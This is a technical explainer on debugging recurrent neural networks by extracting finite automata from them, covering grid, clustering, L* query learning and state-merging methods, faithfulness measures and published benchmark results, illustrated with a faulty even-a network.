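# Debugging recurrent neural networks with extracted automata

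## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what a fault is

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the characters of an email address or the words of a film review, one element at a time. After each element, it updates a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which stores information about the sequence so far.

Nobody can read that memory directly, which makes the network hard to debug. In an ordinary program, a developer can set a breakpoint and read the values of the variables. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSeer*, contrast this with neural networks, where a developer finds high-dimensional vectors and no symbolic values.

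Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to get around the problem through extraction, which means building a finite automaton that imitates a trained RNN. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed and often small number of states. Since 2018, researchers have also used extracted automata to find inputs that a network gets wrong, trace the errors to a cause and repair the network. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024. How much an automaton can help depends on how closely it matches the network and on what counts as a bug.

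### Two machines that read symbol by symbol

Write $x_t$ for the vector that encodes the symbol at step $t$. The network computes its new hidden state from the old one and the symbol:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A recurrent network starts from a fixed initial vector $h_0$ and applies the same function $g$, with the same weights, at every step, so it can read strings of any length. An output function $f$ turns a hidden state into an answer. In a network that accepts or rejects strings, the answer is $f(h_n)$, where $h_n$ is the hidden state after the last symbol.

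The oldest common form of $g$ is the Elman network, $g(h, x) = \tanh(W_x x + W_h h + b)$, in which training sets the matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the vector $b$. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the memory, and uses gates (learned factors between 0 and 1) to control how much of it to keep, overwrite and pass on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) applies gates to the hidden state and has no separate memory.

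A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states and a transition function $\delta$, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings. The strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's form a regular language, because two states are enough to track whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. Strings with correctly balanced parentheses do not form a regular language, because a machine with finitely many states can track nesting only up to some fixed depth.

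The vector $h_0$ corresponds to the initial state and $g$ to $\delta$, while $f$ sorts states into accepting and rejecting. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore treat such a network as a deterministic automaton that may have infinitely many states. They first presented the paper's method in 2018.

Matching a gated network's states to those of an automaton requires some care in defining the network's state. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, prefer Elman networks. They argue that the memory cells of gated networks retain information about earlier states, so the current hidden state alone does not determine the next. For an LSTM, this is true only if the state excludes the memory vector. Weiss and colleagues restore the match by joining the hidden and memory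 vectors and treating the result as the state. Ginn and colleagues' other reason is harder to address by redefining the state. In earlier experiments, automata were more difficult to extract from networks with such complex dynamics.

The main difference between an RNN and a finite automaton is the number of states. An RNN's hidden state is a point in a continuous space, and different strings may always lead to different points. Any extraction method therefore has to treat a group of hidden states as one abstract state, even though two hidden states in the same group may lead to different answers several symbols later. Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond with that language's automaton, which gives a theoretical reason to expect good groups to exist. But the theorem covers only networks that have learned the language,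 and a network being debugged usually has not.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched the correspondence form, and sometimes fail to form, on almost exactly the even-a task. They trained RNNs to report whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones was even or odd. From one network with 100 hidden units, which they trained on all strings up to length 10, they extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. At first it grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton was finite and the network answered correctly on strings far longer than any in its training data.

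Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped abruptly between chance (0.5) and perfect (1.0) as those two settings changed.

### A network that stops counting

Suppose a network should accept the strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's, but after training it stays in an accepting state forever once it has read two a's. The following automaton describes the faulty network.

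| State | Answer | Next state on a | Next state on b | Strings that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | accept | 1 | 0 | no a |
| 1 | reject | 2 | 1 | exactly one a |
| 2 | accept | 2 | 2 | two or more a's |

The network accepts the string aaa, which it should reject under the specification (the written statement of what the network should accept). This is the shortest string that the network classifies incorrectly. Its state trace, the sequence of abstract states that the network passes through, is 0, 1, 2, 2.

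The network's error rate depends on the test set. Among the fifteen strings of length three or less, counting the empty one, it gets only aaa wrong. It makes no errors on a test set in which no string has more than two a's. Among the 1,024 strings of length ten, it gets 502 wrong, nearly half.

### Three things called a bug

The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a machine-learning bug broadly, as any imperfection that causes "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions", and says it may be in the data, the learning program or the software framework. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) found that people use the word for implementation errors, particularly damaging test errors and wrong associations that a model has learned.

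A mistake in the training code or the architecture is the kind of fault closest to a bug in ordinary software. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen types, including a wrong learning rate, a wrong loss function, badly initialised weights and a missing layer. Localising such a fault means identifying the faulty choice, such as the loss function, and repairing it means replacing that choice and retraining. Debuggers for training code look for these faults in the program and the training run. An automaton extracted after training may show the resulting errors in the network's behaviour, but it will not identify the line of code that caused them.

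A wrong answer on one input, such as the network accepting aaa when it should reject it, is a bug in a much narrower sense. We can identify this kind of bug if we know the right answer, even if we can't explain why the network got it wrong.

In the last sense, a fault is a wrong rule that a network has learned despite good test scores. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) includes this in its definition of a model bug, which covers both incorrect predictions and learned "error-causing associations". Adebayo and colleagues created such a bug deliberately by training an image classifier on birds that all appeared against sky and dogs that all appeared against bamboo forest. The classifier learned to tell sky from bamboo, and when shown the backgrounds without animals, it still assigned 97 per cent of them to the matching class.

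RNNs can develop faults that nobody planted. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. During extraction, they found that it also accepted 25.net and 2hs.net, which contain no @ sign. They also trained a GRU on about 44,600 strings of parentheses and letters. It made no errors on the training set but accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses. Both networks had learned rules other than the intended ones, which could not be seen from their scores.

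Extracted automata are mainly useful for finding wrong answers and wrong rules, which are connected in a way familiar from ordinary programs. Course slides from Saarland University describe how a program fails in three stages: the programmer creates a defect, the defect causes an infection (an error in the program's state), and the infection causes a visible failure. Their example is a program that calls its sorting routine with a list length that is one too large. The slides add that some defects never cause an infection and some infections never cause a failure.

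The even-*a* network behaves the same way. Its defect is the learned rule that a third *a* does not change the state. On *aaa* this rule causes a visible failure. On *aaaa* the network takes the same wrong step but still gives the right answer, because four is even and state 2 accepts. A tester who compares only answers will count *aaaa* as a success, but the state trace 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 shows that the network stopped counting after the second *a*.

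### The steps of debugging

*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes debugging a program as "identifying and correcting the root cause of a failure". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that for neural networks, some researchers use the term only for finding the cause, while others require correcting it too. The wider sense is more useful here, because trying to repair a network shows whether the diagnosis helped. Debugging in this sense has five steps.

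The first step is to detect the fault, which in the even-a network means finding a string it misclassifies, such as aaa. Localising the fault means finding the part responsible, which may be an element of the input (the third a), a state or transition (the arrow from state 2 back to itself on a), a training example or a weight. Explaining it means stating the rule the network follows instead of the right one: it rejects a string only if the string has exactly one a. This rule covers every error the network makes, including errors on strings nobody has tested.

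The next step is repair, and *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) distinguishes three kinds: correcting the training program, retraining on added or selected data, and changing the trained model's weights directly. After any of these, the last step is to check that nothing else broke. Saarland University's slides on fixing defects include this step for ordinary software, where regression tests are used, but it is more necessary for a network. Suppose a developer retrains the even-a network with aaa marked "reject". The network may well learn to reject every string with three or more a's, including aaaa, which it used to classify correctly.

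*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) measures such damage as the probability that the repaired model fails on an input that the original got right. The study compared 16 repair methods for deep networks in general, and also measured accuracy, robustness to small input changes and fairness between groups. No method achieved the best repair while also raising accuracy and avoiding losses on the other properties.

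### The argument for debugging by extraction

The argument that a second machine, built to imitate the faulty one, can help with any of these steps depends on four premises.

1. Faithfulness: the automaton behaves like the network.
2. Judgement: someone can tell from the automaton what is wrong.
3. Confirmation: a fault seen in the automaton is also in the network.
4. Locality: the faulty state or transition points to something that can be changed.

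The method's appeal comes from the extracted automaton's faithfulness to the network. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes extracted models as approximations of the network that are easier to analyse. The quality of the approximation can only be stated for a given set of inputs, and the choice of set matters a great deal. Suppose extraction from the faulty even-a network returns the correct two-state automaton. This automaton agrees with the network on 14 of the 15 shortest strings, or 93 per cent, but it does not contain the fault that the developer was looking for. On strings of length ten, the agreement falls to 51 per cent. High agreement on a convenient sample is therefore weak evidence for someone looking for rare errors.

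The even-a network is easy to judge because its specification is an automaton, so a computer can compare it with the extracted automaton and return aaa, a string on which they differ. Judging a network is much harder when nobody can write down what it should do, as with classifying the sentiment of a film review. A person then has to look at the extracted automaton's states and decide which make sense.

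Even with a specification, an unexpected state is not necessarily a fault, so counting states is not enough to tell harmless extra states from harmful ones. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted far more than the necessary two states from a network that solved the parity task perfectly. The extra states were duplicates, and a standard minimisation algorithm merged them. Minimisation does not remove the harmful state 2 of the even-a network, because an a leads from state 0 to rejection but from state 2 to acceptance.

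Some evidence also suggests that people may not make good use of pictures of a model's workings. Adebayo and colleagues had 54 participants assess image classifiers with the help of heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the answer. When a classifier relied on the background, most participants said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, yet they did not firmly reject the model. For most other faults, they judged the model by its answers and largely ignored the maps. The result may not carry over to automata, which describe the whole network rather than its response to one image, but it does mean that their readability needs to be tested on people.

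Checking a single string takes little compute, since it only requires running the network on it. If the automaton accepts aaa and the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious and comes from the extraction. In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) make this check part of their search for errors. The check can make even a poor automaton useful. In the email experiment of Weiss and colleagues, the largest automaton that the extraction proposed had 134 states and predicted the network's answers on the training set little better than guessing, but 25.net was still a genuine error.

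A single run cannot confirm a general claim. The loop at state 2 implies that the network accepts aaaaa, aaaaaaa and so on without end, and nobody can run them all. An automaton without faults also doesn't show that the network has none, since it may have missed them. Someone who wants a list of wrong answers can therefore use an automaton with low faithfulness if they confirm plenty of its faults on the network, but explaining the errors requires the automaton's states and transitions to correspond to what the network does.

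Locality is the boldest of the four. In the automaton, the repair changes only one arrow, the one that leaves state 2 on input a, so that it leads to state 1. State 2 then becomes a duplicate of state 0, and the machine is correct. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the earlier version of the work by Khmelnitsky and colleagues, partly addresses locality by generalising single counterexamples to faulty flows. These are loops that produce any number of inputs with the same error and so give a clue to its source.

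The transition from state 2 cannot simply be redirected in the network, however, because it summarises what $g$ does to a whole region of hidden states. $g$ uses the same weights there as everywhere else, so a change that corrects the third a may disturb the first. A developer could instead change the training data, either by altering the examples that pass through the faulty state or by adding examples if they are lacking. The comparison by You and colleagues gives this version of the premise some support, since methods that adjust or retrain the whole model, often on selected or added data, corrected more errors than those that altered particular layers or neurons. If that holds for RNNs as well, the best use of a faulty state may be to show a developer which strings to train on next.

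## How an automaton is extracted from a recurrent network

A developer with a real network starts from hidden-state vectors rather than from an automaton, as the even-*a* example did. How an extraction method groups these vectors determines whether a fault is still visible in the extracted automaton. In the even-*a* example, if the method groups the hidden states after no *a* with those after two *a*'s, the automaton loses state 2 and no longer shows the error.

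Researchers group hidden states in four main ways. They lay a grid over the hidden-state space, cluster the vectors a network produces, let a learning algorithm query the network, or build a tree of strings and merge its states.

### A grid over the hidden states

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with small networks whose hidden values all lie between 0 and 1. One network, with four hidden units, had learned to reject strings with three 0s in a row, and its hidden states formed clusters. Omlin and Giles treated each cluster as a state of the automaton that the network had learned. To find the clusters, they divided the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals. With $d$ hidden units, this gives $q^d$ cells, each of which may become a state of the automaton.

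1. Make the cell that contains $h_0$ the initial state.
2. From $h_0$, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet and note the cell in which each new vector lands.
3. If the cell is new, add a state for it, copy the network's answer (accept or reject), and continue the search from this vector.
4. If the search has visited the cell before, draw the transition and go no further along that path.
5. Stop when no vector leads to a new cell, then minimise the automaton.

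The search continues only from the first hidden state to reach each cell, which keeps it short but can make it miss a fault. Suppose that in the even-*a* network the hidden state after *aa* lands in the same cell as $h_0$. The search then draws an arrow from state 1 back to state 0 and never feeds the network a third *a*. It returns the correct two-state automaton even though the network is wrong on nearly half of all strings of length ten.

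A finer grid might separate the two vectors, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Eight units with two intervals each, about the size Omlin and Giles used, give 256 cells. Fifty units give $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. The search visits only the cells that some string reaches, but there can still be a great many of them.

Several values of $q$ may give different automata that all fit the training data. Omlin and Giles aim for the smallest such $q$, which suits their goal of recovering the language behind the examples. This rule is poor for debugging, because an automaton extracted with a coarse grid can fit the training strings and still miss a rare fault that a finer grid could reveal.

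### Clusters of recorded vectors

Clustering places the boundaries in the gaps between groups of vectors. The usual algorithm, k-means, requires the number of groups $k$ in advance. It picks $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A Gaussian mixture instead models each group as a bell-shaped distribution with its own width and gives each vector a probability of belonging to each group.

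In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) describe a k-means extraction method based on *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). They run a set of strings through the network, record the hidden state after every prefix and sort these vectors into 20 clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and the state is accepting if most of the cluster's members come from prefixes in the language. The transition on a symbol leads to the cluster that most members move to when the network reads that symbol.

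Majority votes reduce noise, but they can also hide the network's errors. Suppose that k-means with $k = 2$ sorts the even-*a* network's vectors into an accepting and a rejecting cluster. The accepting cluster then holds the vectors of both state 0 and state 2, which behave differently on the next *a*. If the recorded strings have at most three symbols, the vote on *a* is three prefixes to one for moving to the rejecting cluster, and the result is the correct even-*a* automaton. If they have up to ten symbols, prefixes with two or more *a*'s win by 968 to 10, so the accepting cluster loops to itself on *a* and the automaton accepts every string. This automaton agrees with the network on 99 per cent of strings of length ten, because the network rejects only the ten strings with exactly one *a*, but it represents neither the even-*a* rule nor the incorrect rule the network learned.

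With $k = 3$, the algorithm may recover the faulty state if that state's vectors lie far enough from those of state 0. Nobody knows the right $k$ beforehand, so practitioners try several. Weiss and colleagues ran k-means with seven values of $k$ between 1 and 31 and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on a test set.

### Learning by queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm dates from 1987 and was not designed for neural networks. It builds an automaton for an unknown language using two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the language contains a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the queried system and, if it does not, returns a counterexample, which is a string that the two classify differently.

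L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Its rows are prefixes, its columns are suffixes, and each entry records whether the system accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state until their entries differ for a new suffix. The table is closed when extending any row's prefix by one symbol produces the same entries as an existing row. The rows then define an automaton in which each distinct row is a state, and the transition on a symbol leads to the state whose row matches that of the extended prefix.

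The following run on the even-*a* network uses the version of L* in the University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. The table begins with the empty string as its only row and column. The network accepts the empty string and rejects *a*, so *a* needs its own row. The table is then closed, because the network accepts *b* and *aa*, which match the empty string, and rejects *ab*, which matches *a*.

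This table gives a two-state automaton in which *a* switches between the states and *b* leaves the state unchanged. The automaton is correct, and it matches all of the network's outputs so far. If the equivalence query now returns yes, the extraction ends and the developer sees no fault.

Suppose instead that the query returns *aaa*, which the network accepts and the automaton rejects. To find the step where the automaton goes wrong, L* replaces each prefix of *aaa* with the row string for the state it reaches, and checks whether the network still accepts the result. After *a*, the automaton is in the state of row *a*, so the string is unchanged. After *aa*, it is back in the state of the empty string, so only the unread *a* remains, which the network rejects. The suffix *a* therefore distinguishes *aa* from the empty string, and the two should not share a state. L* adds *aa* as a row and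 *a* as a column.

| Prefix | Answer on the prefix alone | Answer on the prefix followed by *a* |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | accept | reject |
| *a* | reject | accept |
| *aa* | accept | accept |

Every further extension matches one of these rows, so the table is closed again. It gives the three-state automaton with the loop at state 2, after runs on eleven different strings.

The notes also give upper bounds on the number of queries. Let $m$ be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language, $|\Sigma|$ the number of symbols and $n$ the length of the longest counterexample. L* needs at most $m$ equivalence queries, at most $m^2(1+|\Sigma|)$ membership queries to fill the table and about $m \log_2 n$ more to process counterexamples. For the even-*a* network, the total is at most 32 membership queries.

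These bounds assume correct answers to equivalence queries, which no general procedure can give for a recurrent network. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2026) cites a proof that the equivalence of a recurrent network and a finite automaton is undecidable. Every practical version of L* for networks therefore replaces the equivalence query with a search that may miss counterexamples, so a fault in the network appears in the automaton only if the search finds a string that exposes it.

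### Deciding which approximation is wrong

The simplest search tries random strings. This works very well for the even-*a* network, because the network and the two-state automaton disagree on more than a quarter of random strings with lengths between 0 and 10. But a hundred random strings without a disagreement show only that the two machines disagree on less than about 3 per cent of such strings, at 95 per cent confidence, so a rarer fault could easily remain.

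Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to guide their search. Alongside the automaton proposed by L*, they keep a second one, the abstraction, which they build using Omlin and Giles's search over a partition of the state space. Their partition starts as a single cell, rather than a fixed grid, and gains new cells only where they are needed. Both automata approximate the same network, so if they differ, at least one is wrong, and running the network on an input where they differ shows which.

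The search explores the two automata in parallel, and two kinds of conflict can stop it. In the simpler kind, the network accepts a string that the L* automaton rejects, or the reverse. The string then goes back to L* as a counterexample.

The other kind arises when two strings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, reach the same cell of the partition but different states of the L* automaton. L* proposes the smallest automaton consistent with its table, so some suffix $s$ must lead to acceptance from one of these states and rejection from the other. The method runs the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If the network and the L* automaton disagree on either string, that string becomes a counterexample. If they agree on both, the network distinguishes $w_1$ from $w_2$, so the cell should not contain both of their hidden states. The method then splits the cell in two with a support vector machine, a classifier that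 places a boundary (here a curved one) as far as possible from the points on either side.

This kind of conflict comes up immediately on the even-*a* network. The empty string and *a* share the only cell but lead to different states of the proposed two-state automaton. The network accepts one and rejects the other, as the automaton does, so the method splits the cell. The next step depends on where the new boundary falls.

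If the boundary only separates accepting from rejecting hidden states, *aa* falls in the same cell as the empty string and reaches the matching state of the L* automaton. The search has already visited that cell, so it doesn't continue to *aaa*. The two automata agree, and the extraction ends without revealing the fault. If the boundary also separates *aa* from the empty string, the search continues to *aaa*, finds that the network accepts it, and returns it to L*.

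To avoid stopping early, Weiss and colleagues make the first split along the ten hidden dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most. Cutting each dimension in two gives up to 1,024 cells. In their experiments on small languages, they also tested 100 random strings before accepting any automaton. For the email and parentheses networks, they supplied one string that belongs to the language and one that does not.

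An ablation shows that the method depends on these precautions. When Weiss and colleagues limited the first split to one dimension and dropped the random strings, the search usually accepted the first automaton that L* proposed. In 17 of 18 settings, the automata had fewer than three states on average, although the target languages needed five or ten. Agreement with the networks fell to between 54 and 75 per cent, from 100 per cent in most settings. Because both precautions were removed together, the ablation does not show which matters more.

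Despite this fragility, L* has an advantage over a fixed grid or clustering. Weiss and colleagues point out that each state of the final automaton is justified by a concrete input to the network, whereas a bad partition can produce states that correspond to nothing in the network. L* also never builds more states than the smallest automaton for the language it is querying, so a developer can detect some errors by counting states. If the specification needs five states and L* returns six, the network does not follow the specification. Van Rossem and Saxe's harmless duplicate states cannot cause a false alarm, because L* does not produce duplicates. However, a network can still violate the specification when L* returns no extra states.

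Using the hidden states to search for counterexamples helped most on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, a language whose nested, balanced pairs rarely appear in uniformly random strings. Weiss and colleagues gave L* 400 seconds on each of two networks trained on this language, a GRU and an LSTM. Random search found only two counterexamples for the GRU and three for the LSTM, while the search through the abstraction found ten and nine. The automata from the abstraction search agreed with their networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings, compared with 87 and 94 per cent for those from random search.

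### Merging the states of a tree

State merging does not use equivalence queries. Merrill and Tsilivis start from a fixed set of strings and build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix. For the strings *aaa* and *b*, the tree has five states, one each for the empty string, *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and *b*. Each state stores the network's output and hidden state for its prefix. The tree does not generalise, because it has no transitions for strings outside the set.

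To make the automaton generalise, the algorithm merges two states if the network accepts both or rejects both, and if their hidden vectors point in almost the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the vectors must exceed $1 - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small tolerance, normally 0.01. The even-*a* network accepts both *aa* and *aaa*. If their vectors are close, their states merge, and the arrow from one to the other becomes the faulty loop. The network also accepts the empty string, so only the distance between its vector and that of *aa* prevents those two states from merging and keeps the fault in the automaton. Merging may leave a state with two arrows for the same symbol, but a standard construction makes the automaton deterministic, and the method then minimises it.

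The extracted automaton depends heavily on the tolerance. For the language of repeated *ab*, a tolerance of 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string, while a very strict tolerance gave a correct automaton with many duplicate states, which minimisation removed.

Merrill and Tsilivis derive a safe tolerance for networks that are nearly saturated, meaning that every hidden value is close to −1 or 1. A fully saturated network has finitely many hidden states. After scaling to length one, any two of them are at least $2/\sqrt{d}$ apart, where $d$ is the number of hidden units. Suppose that each real vector lies within $\varepsilon$ of its saturated version. Two vectors that pass the cosine test are at most $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ apart, so they must belong to the same saturated state if

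$$2\varepsilon + \sqrt{2\kappa} < \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With 100 units and $\kappa = 0.01$, this requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.029. The guarantee applies to the saturated network, whose outputs may differ from those of the real one. A developer also cannot assume that a faulty network is this close to saturation.

Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two symbols, used as a benchmark since the 1980s. Using 300 strings of length ten per language, they recovered the correct automaton in every run for the first six languages and in three runs out of five for the seventh, where accuracy averaged 99.6 per cent. Their k-means baseline matched these results on the first six languages but reached only 57 per cent accuracy on the seventh. All the networks had learned their languages perfectly, so the experiment does not show whether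 merging would preserve a fault.

Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network for the sixth language after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. Both versions had perfect accuracy on the development set, but the later one needed far fewer strings for a correct extraction. Longer training seems to bring hidden states that play the same role closer together, much as van Rossem and Saxe saw states merge in their parity networks. A developer who stops training at the first perfect score may therefore make the automaton harder to extract.

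### Automata with weights and probabilities

The automata so far accept or reject, which suits networks that do the same. When a network returns a number, such as a probability, a weighted automaton is a better match. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, define it by an initial vector $\alpha_0$, a final vector $\alpha_\infty$ and a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$. The value of a string is the product

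$$A(\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \ldots \sigma_n) = \alpha_0^\top A_{\sigma_1} A_{\sigma_2} \cdots A_{\sigma_n} \alpha_\infty$$

A DFA is the special case in which $\alpha_0$ has a 1 for the initial state, each row of each matrix has a single 1 for the next state, and $\alpha_\infty$ has a 1 for every accepting state. For the faulty even-*a* network, $\alpha_\infty$ is $(1, 0, 1)$, and the value of *aaa* is 1. With arbitrary weights, several states can be active at once, some of them with negative weight. This makes the format more expressive, but the developer no longer has a simple state trace because a prefix no longer leads to one state. A probabilistic deterministic automaton is a compromise that is in one state at a time and gives each state a probability for every next symbol and for the end of the string.

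Query learning also works for weighted automata if the table holds numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. The infinite version of this table is called a Hankel matrix, and its rank equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes the function. In December 2025, Wickramasinghe and colleagues proposed combining this approach with a partition of the hidden states, which the search refines as it goes. They had not yet implemented it.

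An automaton extracted from a language model, which predicts the next symbol, can sometimes be unweighted. Weiss and colleagues use a threshold $t$ to convert the language model into a network that accepts or rejects strings. The converted network accepts a string if the model gives every symbol in it, and then the end of the string, a probability of at least $t$. L* can be applied to this network as before, but a different threshold defines a different language, so the faults may differ too.

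### Speed and accuracy

Weiss and colleagues published the most useful comparison of these methods in 2024, in the journal version of their L* work. They generated 30 random automata with five or ten states over three or five symbols. For each automaton, they trained three two-layer LSTMs and three two-layer GRUs, with 50, 100 and 500 hidden units per layer, for a total of 180 networks. They then extracted automata from every network with L*, k-means and a grid with two intervals per dimension.

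Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks, for target languages with three symbols. Agreement is the share of random strings of length 100 on which the automaton and the network give the same answer. Many grid extractions ran out of time and left transitions missing, so the table gives their coverage, which is the share of the same strings that the automaton can read to the end.

| Network | Hidden units | States in target | L*: agreement (time) | k-means: agreement (time) | Grid: coverage (states) |
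|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 5 | 100% (7 s) | 85% (49 s) | 100% (16,868) |
| LSTM | 500 | 5 | 100% (10 s) | 86% (275 s) | 42% (60,295) |
| LSTM | 50 | 10 | 88% (31 s) | 65% (53 s) | 44% (77,538) |
| LSTM | 500 | 10 | 100% (16 s) | 89% (251 s) | 0% (64,720) |
| GRU | 50 | 5 | 100% (5 s) | 100% (22 s) | 100% (21,359) |
| GRU | 500 | 5 | 100% (6 s) | 100% (85 s) | 13% (82,933) |
| GRU | 50 | 10 | 92% (29 s) | 84% (28 s) | 27% (100,417) |
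| GRU | 500 | 10 | 100% (12 s) | 99% (93 s) | 0% (82,378) |

The grid method had 500 seconds per network but still failed on the larger ones. When its automata could process a string, they nearly always gave the same answer as the network. This may only be because each hidden state had its own cell, in which case the automaton is closer to a list of observations than to an explanation.

K-means did as well as L* on GRUs with five-state targets but clearly worse on LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues do not settle why. K-means also failed on the email network from their earlier experiment, where even with 100 clusters it produced an automaton that rejects every string.

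L* had the shortest time limit, 30 seconds, and the best results in almost every case. Its first row is the most informative for debugging. The LSTMs in that row had a test accuracy that rounds to 100 per cent, and the extracted automata agreed with them almost perfectly, but the automata averaged 10.8 states for languages that need five. By the counting argument above, at least some of these networks had not learned their language exactly.

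The latest refinement of the method makes the splitting of cells cheaper. Wickramasinghe and colleagues presented it in October 2025. Where Weiss and colleagues fit a support vector machine, they take the two conflicting hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$ and cut the cell with the flat surface halfway between them. A vector $h$ falls on one side or the other according to the sign of

$$(h_2 - h_1) \cdot \left(h - \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\right)$$

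which amounts to asking whether $h$ is closer to $h_2$ or to $h_1$. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tried this on the Tomita languages and 20 other regular languages, with 16 hidden units and a limit of ten seconds. The automata matched the networks on every test string for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. Extraction was significantly slower when they put support vector machines back into the same program, although the difference was small for GRUs. Starting from k-means clusters instead of a single cell brought no significant gain in speed.

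Extraction failed on two LSTM networks. One had learned, with 99 per cent accuracy, to accept strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. An exact automaton for that language needs 32 states, but the one extracted after ten seconds had 28 and agreed with the network on only 68 per cent of strings. For the other network, agreement was 94 per cent, but few test strings belonged to the language, and the F1 score, which ignores correct rejections, was 0.19. The search tried no strings longer than the maximum training length, which was 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for the three-letter one, so it could not find faults that appear only on longer strings.

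Faster splits would have helped little with the networks that most needed debugging. Weiss and colleagues also trained 40 networks on languages with ten states and ten symbols, and these reached only 74 to 79 per cent accuracy on average. No extraction finished. After 50 seconds the L* automata had between 113 and 141 states on average and agreed with their networks on 76 to 86 per cent of strings. After 1,000 seconds they had over 700 states, but agreement had risen only to between 81 and 90 per cent. The equivalence searches took less than 1.5 seconds each on average. Nearly all the time went into filling the observation table, and in every 1,000-second run a single update of the automaton took more than 314 seconds. Weiss and colleagues suggest trying a more efficient variant of L* next, such as the TTT algorithm of 2014.

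## When the automaton behaves like the network

The automata extracted from Weiss and colleagues' hardest networks agreed with those networks on 81 to 90 per cent of strings. Whether that is good enough depends on which strings were tested and how often the network itself is wrong. Even 99.9 per cent agreement can be too low for someone looking for a rare error.

### Agreement on which inputs?

Let $R$ be the network, $A$ the automaton and $D$ a distribution over strings, such as random strings of length 100. Faithfulness is the probability that the two give the same answer on a string $w$ drawn from $D$:

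$$F_D(A, R) = \Pr_{w \sim D}[A(w) = R(w)]$$

If the automaton and the network agree on 99.9 per cent of strings, they disagree on about 1,000 in a million. Suppose the network breaks the specification on 800 strings in that million. All 800 may be among the 1,000 disagreements. Since there are only two possible answers, the automaton is then right on every string the network gets wrong, so it shows none of the network's faults. On the other 200 disagreements the automaton is wrong and the network is right, so every fault the developer sees in the automaton is one the network doesn't have.

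If the network's error rate is $e$ and the automaton disagrees with it at rate $d$, the automaton must reproduce the network's errors on at least a share $e - d$ of all inputs. When $d$ is at least $e$, it may reproduce none of them. In the extreme case, as with the correct two-state automaton for the even-*a* network, the automaton is identical to the specification. Its faithfulness then equals the network's accuracy, so its score rises as the network improves, even though it is useless for debugging.

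A more useful measure counts only the strings on which the network breaks the specification $S$:

$$\Pr_{w \sim D}[A(w) = R(w) \mid R(w) \neq S(w)]$$

A developer can estimate this only after collecting some errors, but it does test whether an automaton accounts for the failures already found.

More sampling helps less than it seems to. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the automaton and the network disagree on fewer than one string in a million, a developer needs them to agree on all of about three million random strings. A small network can process that many, but if there is a specification, the developer could use the same runs to test the network against it directly.

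### Why a finite automaton should exist

Theory gives some reason to expect a faithful automaton. As Ginn and colleagues summarise it, Casey's 1996 theorem covers networks that robustly learn a regular language, and a short argument shows why robustness matters. Take two strings $u$ and $v$ that lead to different states of the smallest automaton for the language. There must be a suffix $s$ for which exactly one of $us$ and $vs$ is in the language. If $u$ and $v$ left the network in the same hidden state, it would give the same answer for $us$ and $vs$, and one answer would be wrong.

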